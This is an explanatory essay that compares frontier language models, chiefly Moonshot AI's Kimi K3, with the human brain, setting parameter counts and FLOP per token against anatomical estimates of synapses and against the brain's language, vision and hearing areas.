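# Comparing frontier language models with the human brain in parameters and operations

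## Synapses, weights, tokens and operations

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The human brain is a network of cells that influence one another through connections called synapses. Training changes the values of weights and experience changes the strength of synapses, so people often compare the number of weights in a model with the number of synapses in the brain. They also compare the model's arithmetic with an estimate of the computing rate that would match the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi K3 is a good worked example because anyone can download its weights and check how they fit together.

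### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion of them. Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the textbook account of how one neuron affects another. A neuron maintains a difference in electrical potential across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells, which arrive mostly on branches called dendrites, push that potential up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon, the cell's long output fibre.

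The axon ends in many small terminals, each separated by a thin gap from the neuron it signals to. This junction is called a synapse. When a spike reaches the terminal, calcium enters and can trigger the release of molecules that drift across the gap and open channels in the receiving cell. This shifts the receiving cell's potential slightly towards or away from its threshold.

The size of the shift varies from synapse to synapse. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of one spike as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the two cells. This change, called plasticity, is why people think of synapses as storing what the brain has learned. The single number leaves out a good deal. For example, neurons also release gases and small proteins that spread well beyond any single synapse, and a count of synapses doesn't include them.

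Saplakoglu's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) traces the idea of neurons as computing units to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In 1943 they described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could do simple calculations. Artificial neural networks descend from that simplification. They kept the idea of many units with adjustable connections but left out nearly all of the brain's chemistry.

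### Weights and the 2-FLOP rule

In a language model, a weight (or parameter; the two words mean the same thing here) is a number that multiplies an input. Take a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs. Every input feeds every output, so the layer needs 3 × 2 = 6 weights. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3. With weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 for output A, and 1, 4 and −0.5 for output B, the computer works out:

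A = (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 6

B = (1 × 2) + (4 × 1) + (−0.5 × 3) = 4.5

That takes six multiplications, one for each weight. It also takes four additions, two to sum the three products for each output, or six if the computer adds each product to a running total that starts from zero. The difference is negligible in a real layer with 7,168 inputs, where each output needs 7,168 multiplications and 7,167 additions.

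Engineers call one such addition or multiplication a floating-point operation, or FLOP, after the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. The toy layer takes about 12 FLOP for 6 weights, or 2 FLOP per weight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives the general rule that multiplying a list of P numbers by an N × P grid of weights requires 2NP FLOP. The grid holds NP weights, so a layer of any size takes 2 FLOP per weight.

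A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words of training text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K3). This list then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a layer design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts.

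Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies the current token's list by three grids of weights to produce three new lists, the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Next, it averages the tokens' values, giving a larger share to tokens with higher totals. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a layer might give "cat" a large share when the model processes "it". A fourth grid of weights turns the average into an update to the current token's list.

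The feed-forward part then runs the updated list through two or three more grids of weights, much like the toy layer, with a simple nonlinear function in between. Without that function, several grids in a row could do no more than one. The feed-forward part processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, a final grid turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

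Almost all of this work consists of multiplying lists by grids of weights, so the cost of one token is about 2 FLOP for each weight that the token passes through. Kaplan and colleagues write the full cost as

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × tokens of context × length of the list

where N is the number of weights, leaving out the lookup table, which involves no multiplication. The second term is there because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both of those come from the text, so no count of weights covers them. For short texts the term is small. It grows with the length of the text, though, and How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover for an ordinary transformer at eight times the length of the list: with lists of about 8,000 numbers, attention's extra arithmetic overtakes the rest at around 64,000 tokens. The 2-FLOP rule is therefore a good guide for a question and an answer,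 and an underestimate for a model with a long book in front of it.

### Mixture of experts

The rule as stated assumes that every token passes through every weight. That was true of most early language models, and it meant that a model with ten times the weights cost ten times as much to run. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, separated the two. They replaced one part of their network with up to thousands of small feed-forward networks, which they called experts, and added a gating network that scores the experts afresh for each position in the text. Only the few with the highest scores run. The output is their weighted sum,

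y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the input x and Gᵢ(x) is its gate value. The gate value is zero for nearly every expert, and the computer skips any expert whose gate value is zero.

On a benchmark of about a billion words of news text, the best earlier model had 151 million weights and did 151 million operations per word. One of the new models had 4.3 billion weights and did 8.9 million operations per word. It predicted the next word slightly better after the same number of passes through the training text, with 28 times the weights and 6% of the operations per word. These operation counts treat a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting them separately doubles the totals, and the difference in convention still causes confusion.

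Kimi K3 also has two parameter counts. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, the weights the model stores, and 104 billion active parameters, the weights it uses to process one token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes how the model chooses which experts to run. In a feed-forward layer, a router (the current name for the gating network) computes a score for each of 896 experts, and the top 16 run. Two further experts run for every token. Each of the 896 has three grids of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or about 33 million weights. One layer stores about 29.6 billion weights in these experts, and a token uses about 530 million of them, less than 2%. Across the whole model, a token uses nearly 4% of the weights, because the attention weights and the always-on experts are used for every token.

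The router chooses which parameters are active at every layer and for every token, so the 104 billion weights used for one token are partly different from the 104 billion used for the next. The active parameters are therefore not a fixed small model inside the large one, and a page of text can use far more of the model than any single token does. Total parameters are the right number for questions about what a model stores. Arithmetic depends on the active parameters, at about 2 FLOP per active weight per token under the 2-FLOP rule.

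### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP count is an amount, like a distance, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like a speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the rate, which is easy to confuse with the count, so Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write out the "/s" in *How to Scale Your Model*.

FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, so dividing the first by the second gives a time. Carlsmith reports that training ResNet-152, an image classifier, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and that a V100, a graphics chip in common use at the time, can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One V100 would therefore need about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to do the training. Someone who overlooks the units may conclude that the training needed 100,000 chips. The 28-hour estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the chip runs at its rated speed. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip may deliver only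 a tenth of that speed if it spends its time moving weights in and out of memory, in which case the training would take nearly 12 days.

The number of operations a language model performs per second depends on how fast it is run. A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. That is 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second and 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, although the model gives the same answers at both speeds. Brain estimates are nearly always rates, so any comparison must first set the model's speed in tokens per second.

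### Where the counting came from

Before language models existed, people compared brains and machines by such counts to forecast when artificial intelligence would arrive. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina. Computer vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times the retina's size, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Extrapolating from the fall in computing prices, Moravec predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy around 2023. Both knew their brain figures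 were uncertain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled starting at 10¹² in the 1970s and moving to 10¹³ before settling on 10¹⁴, while the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halved the figure and kept the year. Kurzweil argued that when computing power grows exponentially, even an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) moves the date by relatively few years. That is a fair defence of the hardware date, but AI also requires the right software, and Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Such comparisons continued with language models, which are commonly described by their number of weights and, as networks of adjustable connections, invite comparison with the brain more readily than desktop computers did.

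Moravec estimated the brain's memory as well as its speed, allowing one byte for each synapse. A comparison with a language model needs both, plus a third quantity that a synapse count does not give. Stored connections are the brain's synapses and the model's total parameters, which store what has been learned. A model's arithmetic operations can be calculated with the 2-FLOP rule, but for the brain there are only indirect estimates of the rate that would be enough to match what it does. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Having enough storage does not make up for too little computing speed, or the reverse. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

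Memory in use is the information a system holds about the task in front of it, such as the start of a sentence while the end is still arriving. In a transformer it consists mainly of the keys and values of the tokens so far, which the program saves to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. The saved keys and values are separate from the weights, and the store that holds them starts empty with each new text. It can be large. How To Scale Your Model calculates a size of 8 gigabytes for a mid-sized model with about 8,000 tokens of text.

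## Kimi K3's weights and the brain's synapses, counted side by side

Moonshot AI knows exactly how many weights Kimi K3 has, because its engineers chose the size of every grid of weights. Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, so every published figure is an extrapolation from small samples of tissue. The better estimates run from about 1 × 10¹⁴ to a little over 3 × 10¹⁴. On those figures, the brain has between 36 and 115 synapses for each weight in Kimi K3.

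### How anatomists estimate the number of synapses

The usual estimate of synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of connections per neuron. Drachman's *Do we have brain to spare?* (2005), which BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes, gives about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 connections each, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

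The underlying studies measured the density of synapses in small volumes of tissue and the size of the whole neocortex, rather than counting the connections on a sample of neurons. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), the researchers took one randomly chosen hemisphere from each brain and divided its neocortex into four regions. To find a region's volume, they laid a grid of points over evenly spaced slices and counted the points that fell on neocortex. To find the density of synapses, they stained small blocks of tissue and compared neighbouring thin sections under an electron microscope, counting a synapse only if it appeared in one section and not in the next. This rule, which anatomists call the disector, gives a large synapse, which runs through many sections, the same chance of being counted as a small one.

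In five young men, the neocortex had an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. About two-thirds of that variance came from imprecise sampling, so the men's actual totals probably varied less. To check whether synapses disappear between death and preservation, the researchers kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs under the conditions usual for human bodies. After two days, synapse density was 3.9% lower, a change too small to distinguish from chance. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), which is based on the same kind of counting, gives a total of about 150 trillion.

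The figure of 7,000 connections per neuron appears to come from dividing the 150 trillion synapses by a neuron count. BioNumbers cites a 1997 count by Pakkenberg and Gundersen that found an average of 21 billion neocortical neurons, which gives about 7,100 synapses each. Multiplying 7,000 by a neuron count from a different study can therefore give a misleading total. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cerebral cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The lowest would give 71 trillion synapses, less than half of what the electron microscope found. But if the same volume of tissue held only 10.2 billion neurons, each would have more synapses, about 14,700, and there would be no reason to expect a lower total.

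It is also possible to undercount synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid counting each synapse twice, once for each cell it joins. This is right if the figure per neuron includes both the synapses where a cell receives signals and those where it sends them, but wrong for the figure of 7,000, which already counts each synapse once.

### Why published figures run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵

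The estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses covers only the neocortex. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found no convincing measurements of synaptic density elsewhere in the brain, so it used volume and energy use as proxies. The neocortex accounts for about 80% of the brain's volume and about 44% of its energy use. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapse count is proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. That gives a whole-brain total of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

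Both proxies are crude, but the neuron counts support the lower end. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the other 70 billion are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and these have only a handful of synapses each. Even with ten synapses each, 70 billion cells would add less than a trillion. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 each, but there are far fewer of them. The other structures at the front of the brain, such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia, probably hold another 5 to 8 billion neurons, according to BioNumbers. If those had 7,000 synapses each, they would add 35 to 56 trillion, for a total of 1.8 to 2.0 × 10¹⁴. This total is a guess, because the average of 7,000 comes from a different tissue, but it suggests that 3.2 × 10¹⁴ is a high estimate.

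Textbooks disagree about the number of synapses even in the cortex alone. AI Impacts cites one by Shepherd that gives 60 trillion and one by Koch that gives 240 trillion. Koch gives twice as many cortical neurons as Shepherd, 20 billion rather than 10 billion, and his figures work out to twice as many synapses per neuron, 12,000 rather than 6,000.

The figures near 10¹⁵ have weaker support. The Wikipedia article that AI Impacts consulted in 2015 listed 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. The article had apparently applied Drachman's average for the neocortex to every neuron in the brain, including the tens of billions of granule cells. It also put a three-year-old's brain at 10¹⁵ synapses and an adult's at 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴, so some of the larger figures may describe small children.

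Treating a large neuron as typical also makes the synapse count too high. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that a single pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses. If all 16 billion neurons in the cortex formed that many, the total would be 480 trillion. But the same article gives about 100 trillion spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit, for the whole human cortex, or about 6,000 per neuron.

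### Checking the total against electron microscopy

Newer studies reconstruct blocks of human brain tissue in three dimensions, which gives an independent check on the synapse count. The cortex's synapses are in its grey matter, which fills roughly half a litre, or 500,000 cubic millimetres. Multiplying the synapse density in a block by that volume gives a rough total for the cortex.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest reconstruction, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reports that it contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Scaling up the synapse count gives 7.5 × 10¹³ for the whole cortex. The magazine also describes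 the block as a millionth of the brain, and multiplying 150 million by a million gives the familiar figure of 1.5 × 10¹⁴. That agreement is partly luck, because much of the brain is white matter, which is long-distance wiring with few synapses.

The computer simulation in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes a much higher density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex. That would be 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in all, more than four times the total from the reconstructed block.

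Studies that look closely at tiny volumes fall between the two. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* examined the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, using 63 stacks of images that covered about a 35,000th of a cubic millimetre. The researchers identified 12,974 synapses and kept 8,605 after discarding those that were incomplete or touched the wrong edges of the counting frame. In the outermost layer they counted 1,345 in 2,585 cubic micrometres, which is 520 million per cubic millimetre, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ across the cortex. They deliberately avoided cell bodies and blood vessels, so the density of whole tissue must be lower. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* found 330 to 470 million per cubic millimetre in people whose brains contained the small deposits named in its title, which would give 1.7 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴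 across the cortex.

Animal tissue is a poor substitute for human tissue when estimating the number of synapses in the human brain. *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field* reports an average of 0.67 synapses per cubic micrometre in the human hippocampus, compared with 1.72 to 2.53 in the layers of the same region in mice. An estimate of human synapses based on rodent density could easily be three times too high.

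The modern densities imply 0.75 × 10¹⁴ to 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, about the same fourfold spread as in the textbooks. The whole-hemisphere counts deserve the most weight because they sampled all four regions of the neocortex in five brains, while the reconstructed block is one piece from one patient. They give about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the neocortex, so 10¹⁴ is a low round number for the whole brain, and no good measurement supports 10¹⁵.

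### The ratios

The technical report for *Kimi K3* gives 2.78 trillion total parameters and 104.2 billion active ones. The layer sizes in *GC-MoE K3* let us check both figures. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 have 896 experts each, with 29.6 billion expert weights per layer. Together these experts hold 2.72 trillion weights, or 98% of the total. Each token uses 16 of these experts per layer, which total 48.6 billion weights across the 92 layers. The other 55.6 billion active weights, a little over half, are the same for every token and are mostly in attention and the always-on experts.

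The table divides several synapse counts by each of the two parameter counts.

| Synapse count | What it describes | Synapses per stored weight | Synapses per active weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁴ | common round figure | 36 | 960 |
| 1.64 × 10¹⁴ | neocortex only, average of five men | 59 | 1,600 |
| 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | whole brain, AI Impacts' low end | 65 | 1,700 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | whole brain, AI Impacts' high end | 115 | 3,100 |
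| 1 × 10¹⁵ | top of the published range | 360 | 9,600 |

For questions about how much each system could have learned, the ratio to use is 36 to 115, which compares all of the brain's synapses with all of Kimi K3's weights.

The ratio of 960 to 3,100 is lopsided because it compares all the synapses in a brain with only the parameters Kimi K3 uses to process a single token. Synapses are not all active at once either, since each one waits for a spike. A matching figure for the brain would count the synapses used in the fraction of a second it takes to read a word, and no anatomical study provides that. The active parameter count belongs in comparisons of operations, so the ratio does not show that Kimi K3 holds a thousand times less than the brain. That comparison requires the model's total parameter count.

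The ratios to stored weights also hold for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it has the same number of parameters, 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. The main change to attention affects 24 of the 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### Closed models

Kimi K3 was the largest open model when it came out, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* placed its overall performance behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the same ratios for those models.

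The best available indication of undisclosed model sizes is an August 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, near the size of Anthropic's Mythos. If 10 trillion is the total, the brain has about 10 to 32 synapses per stored weight of such a model. The number of weights that would be active for each token is unknown. Uncertainty about the brain's synapse count affects the ratio nearly as much as uncertainty about model size. Going from the low synapse count to the high one changes the ratio by a factor of 3.2, and going from Kimi K3 to a 10-trillion-parameter model changes it by a factor of 3.6.

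### One weight at every position in the text

Even if both counts were exact, a weight and a synapse would be different units, because a model can use one weight in many places. *GC-MoE K3* represents the input to a feed-forward layer as a table with one row of 7,168 numbers for each token, and the layer multiplies every row by the same grids of weights. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the layer therefore uses each router weight 1,000 times, once for each row. It uses a weight in one of the 896 experts only for the tokens that the router sends to that expert, which would be about 18 of the 1,000 if the router spread them evenly.

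A synapse joins one particular neuron to another, so a brain that needs the same operation in many places at once has to build the circuit many times. For example, an image-recognition program can look for edges with a filter of 3 × 3 = 9 weights and slide that filter across a million positions in a picture. A brain has to detect edges all over the visual field at once, and a separate nine-synapse detector at each of a million positions would take 9 million synapses. Each weight in this example replaces a million synapses, and some people conclude that a weight is equivalent to many synapses and that a synapse count exaggerates the brain's size.

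Language is a much weaker case, because words arrive one after another. A listener's brain can process each word with the same synapses it used for the last one. Reading is similar, because the eyes move along the line and bring each word in turn to the small central patch of the retina where vision is sharpest. The brain reuses its synapses over time, much as the model reuses its weights across positions in the text. Kimi K3 can process many tokens of a long prompt at once, which makes it faster, but it loses this advantage over a brain when it writes its answer, because it then applies the same weights one token at a time.

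One synapse could do the work of several weights when the same operation has to be repeated. The brain's circuits contain loops, so a signal can pass through the same synapses repeatedly while a person thinks about a single word. A token goes through Kimi K3's 93 layers once, and each layer has its own weights. If the model needs the same operation at layer 20 and at layer 60, it must learn and store that operation twice.

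How far could repeated circuits shrink the brain's count? Say that a share f of its S synapses belongs to circuits that exist in n identical copies, and count each such circuit only once. The number of distinct synapses is then

distinct synapses = S × (1 − f + f/n)

If half of all synapses were in circuits with 1,000 copies each, counting each circuit only once would leave just over half of the synapses, and the ratio of synapses to weights would fall from 36 to 18. More copies would barely lower it further, because the other half of the synapses would still count in full. To bring 10¹⁴ synapses down to Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights, at least 97% of them would have to be in copied circuits, however many copies there were. Starting from 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the share would have to be over 99%.

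Nobody has measured f, but there are reasons to doubt that it is so high. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes counts showing that the density of neurons varies between species, between areas of the cortex and between layers. These counts challenged an earlier view that the cortex consists of columns with the same number of neurons in every mammal, which would have made it look like one repeated module. Two circuits with the same layout are also copies only if their synapses have the same strengths. Experience changes those strengths separately in each circuit, so two circuits that have learned different things both belong in the count. Reuse might plausibly reduce the ratio by a factor of about two, mostly because of vision and the other senses, but it can't provide a general rate for converting weights into synapses.

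## Comparing a model with only the language areas of the brain

Much of the human brain does work that a language model never has to do, such as keeping the body upright or judging how hard to grip a cup. It therefore seems fairer to compare a model's weights with only the synapses that handle language. In 2022 a machine-learning researcher roughly estimated that the brain's language areas had about as many synapses as the largest language models had weights. If that were right, one synapse would correspond to about one weight, and most of the 36 to 115 synapses that the brain has for each weight in Kimi K3 would be outside the language areas.

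### The 2022 estimate, step by step

The estimate starts from the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex. Neurologists have linked two regions with language since the nineteenth century, Broca's area in the left frontal lobe and Wernicke's area in the left temporal lobe. Together they take up three of the roughly 50 areas on a standard anatomical map, or about 6% of the cortex. The researcher estimated that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 400 to 700 billion synapses in total. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion weights. It was better than people at some language tasks and worse at others, so the researcher judged it roughly human-level and concluded that weights and synapses were equivalent to within one or two orders of magnitude.

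The neuron count is lower than the share of cortex implies, since 6% of 16 billion is 960 million. The researcher thought 6% a little high, which may explain the difference. This discrepancy matters much less than the number of synapses per neuron. The estimate uses 1,000, the bottom of a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for pyramidal cells, partly because other neurons probably have fewer and partly because 1,000 is easy to work with. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, the same areas would have 4 to 7 trillion synapses, or 7 to 13 for each of PaLM's weights.

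The electron microscope counts favour the higher figure. They give about 150 trillion synapses for the neocortex, which is over 9,000 for each of 16 billion neurons. With only 1,000 each, the whole cortex would have 16 trillion, about a ninth of what anatomists found. In fact the neuron count is unnecessary here, because if synapses are spread fairly evenly,

synapses in a region ≈ share of the cortex × 1.5 × 10¹⁴

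A 6% share then gives 9 trillion synapses, or 17 per PaLM weight. The parity came from the choice of 1,000.

Models with similar language ability can also have very different numbers of weights. DeepMind's Chinchilla, another 2022 model, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher with a quarter of the weights (70 billion against 280 billion) because it trained on far more text. A match between one model and one patch of cortex is therefore weak evidence for an exchange rate.

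### Which parts of the brain handle language

Broca's and Wernicke's areas are also a poor choice of region. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) points out that researchers have defined both areas by location but have disagreed about the location. The patient who made Broca's area famous could say only "tan", but had no other trouble with language or thinking. Later work suggests that the area plans the movements of speech. It responds about as strongly when people say nonsense syllables as when they say real words. The area that Wernicke described may be one that recognises speech sounds, and that area responds just as strongly to a language the listener doesn't know. A model that reads and writes text doesn't need to plan speech movements or recognise speech sounds.

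Fedorenko's group locates the brain's language areas using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. People in the scanner read sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. Both tasks require looking at letters, so areas that respond more to the sentences are probably processing meaning or grammar. The researchers locate these areas separately in each person because their positions vary, and averaging many brains blurs them into neighbouring areas. The language areas are mostly on the outer side of the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they respond to speech, writing and sign language.

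Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, measured how much tissue this involves. They scanned 772 adults on the reading task and also had some of them listen to passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and remember positions on a grid. Twenty regions responded to both written and spoken language, and responded less to the grid task. The language-responsive tissue in those regions averaged 22.1 cubic centimetres per person, including 15.2 in the five main areas on the left. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) compares the size of the whole network to that of a strawberry.

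Wolna and colleagues put the language network at about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter. Dividing their average volume for the network by their average for grey matter, which is 942 cubic centimetres on the same enlarged template, gives only 2.3%. If the network also has 2.3% to 3.5% of the cortex's synapses, it has roughly 3.5 to 5 trillion. That is 6 to 10 synapses for each weight in PaLM, and between one and two for each weight in Kimi K3. So the 2022 estimate used the wrong areas but wasn't far off on their size, and someone repeating the comparison with Kimi K3 could again claim parity, this time with a better synapse count.

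I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because the standard deviation was 12.8 cubic centimetres, more than half the average.

Some of that spread is probably noise, because the measured volume depends on how many points in a scan pass a statistical threshold. Each point is a cube 2 millimetres across. At the density of the reconstructed block of temporal cortex, it would hold over a billion synapses, and a scan can't show how many of them take part in language.

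Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a published reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language doesn't sit in a small, fixed set of regions. Wolna and colleagues accept that a story can engage many parts of the brain, but they don't count areas that recognise faces as language areas, because a photograph of a face can activate them as well as a description. A study reported by Stanford University (2026) found the network in more than 1,900 scans, even when people were resting or doing a puzzle, which is good evidence that it is a stable unit. But a person may also need other areas to understand a story, so this evidence doesn't settle which parts of the brain to compare with a model.

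### Knowledge and reasoning outside the language network

The language network does much less than a current language model. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it responds little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. It also responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected paragraph, so other areas must track the story.

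Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. People whose injuries are mostly confined to the language areas can lose the ability to speak and understand language but keep their mathematics, general reasoning and social understanding. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use such evidence to argue that language and thought can each fail without the other. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) propose that the language system reaches only a shallow understanding and passes information to other systems for deeper understanding. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Fedorenko says the language network handles at most eight to ten words at a time and compares it to early language models.

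People use Kimi K3, unlike early language models, to write programs and answer questions about long documents. In a person, those tasks depend heavily on brain tissue outside the language network. Comparing all of the model's weights with the language network alone therefore leaves out most of what the brain would use for the same tasks.

If we count only the brain's language areas, we should also count only the weights a model needs for language. Nobody can isolate those weights in Kimi K3, but small models offer a hint about how many are needed. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, then test how well a model's internal numbers for the same text predict the recordings. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as larger ones did, and that predictions got worse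 at around 1 billion. If language needs 3 billion weights, the 3.5 to 5 trillion synapses in the brain's language areas would amount to more than 1,000 synapses per weight.

Like the first ratio, this one can't be used to convert between models and brains. The same study found that a model's skill with language does not always track how well it matches brain activity, so 3 billion weights may be enough to predict a blurry scan but too few to match a person's command of language. Still, some evidence suggests that these predictions pick up grammar more than reasoning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed models through training and found that a difference between predictions for the left and right halves of the brain appeared as the models learned to produce grammatical text. The difference did not track the models' scores on tests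 of using language in the world.

### Vision and hearing

By its author's own account, the method behind the 2022 estimate didn't work well for vision and hearing. Vision takes up about 30% of the cortex, which at 1,000 synapses per neuron gives 3 to 5 trillion synapses. Many image models of the time had a billion weights or fewer, so by this method they should have been thousands of times too small to compete with human vision, but they seemed much closer than that. Hearing takes up about 7% of the cortex, yet OpenAI's Whisper, with between one and two billion weights, transcribed speech nearly as well as people do.

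| Ability | Synapses at 1,000 per neuron | Model of 2022 | Synapses per weight | The same at 10,000 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.4–0.7 trillion | PaLM, 540 billion weights | 0.7–1.3 | 7–13 |
| Hearing | 0.7–1 trillion | Whisper, 1–2 billion weights | 350–1,000 | 3,500–10,000 |
| Vision | 3–5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, 0.9 billion weights | 3,300–5,600 | 33,000–56,000 |

The ratios in the three rows differ by a factor of several thousand, so no single conversion rate fits them all. Changing the assumed number of synapses per neuron doesn't close the gap, because it scales all three ratios by the same factor.

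Later models have not grown towards the predicted sizes. Meta's DINOv3, a 2025 vision model that other programs can use to classify images, outline objects and judge depth, has about 7 billion weights in its largest version. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B, also from 2025, transcribes English speech with about 600 million weights, fewer than Whisper has. Specialised vision and speech models can be very useful at a tiny fraction of the size the method calls for.

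The researcher suggested that either the models are more efficient or the brain is solving a harder problem. Both probably play a part. Reusing weights across a picture explains some of the gap in vision, but reuse explains less of the gap in hearing, where sounds arrive in sequence as words do. The auditory cortex also has to locate sounds, recognise voices and follow music, while Whisper only has to produce a transcript. A mismatch in tasks also undermines the language comparison, though in that case the brain region does less than the model.

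### Byrnes's tenth of the cortex

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) also compares a language model with part of the cortex, but estimates how much information that part holds instead of counting its synapses. Byrnes suggests that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that a 2022 language model also contained, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. The areas include the angular gyrus and parts of the temporal lobe and prefrontal cortex. Fedorenko and colleagues dropped the angular gyrus from the language network because it responds strongly to meaningful things other than language. Byrnes is counting general knowledge as well as language, so it makes sense that this share of the cortex is larger than the language network's.

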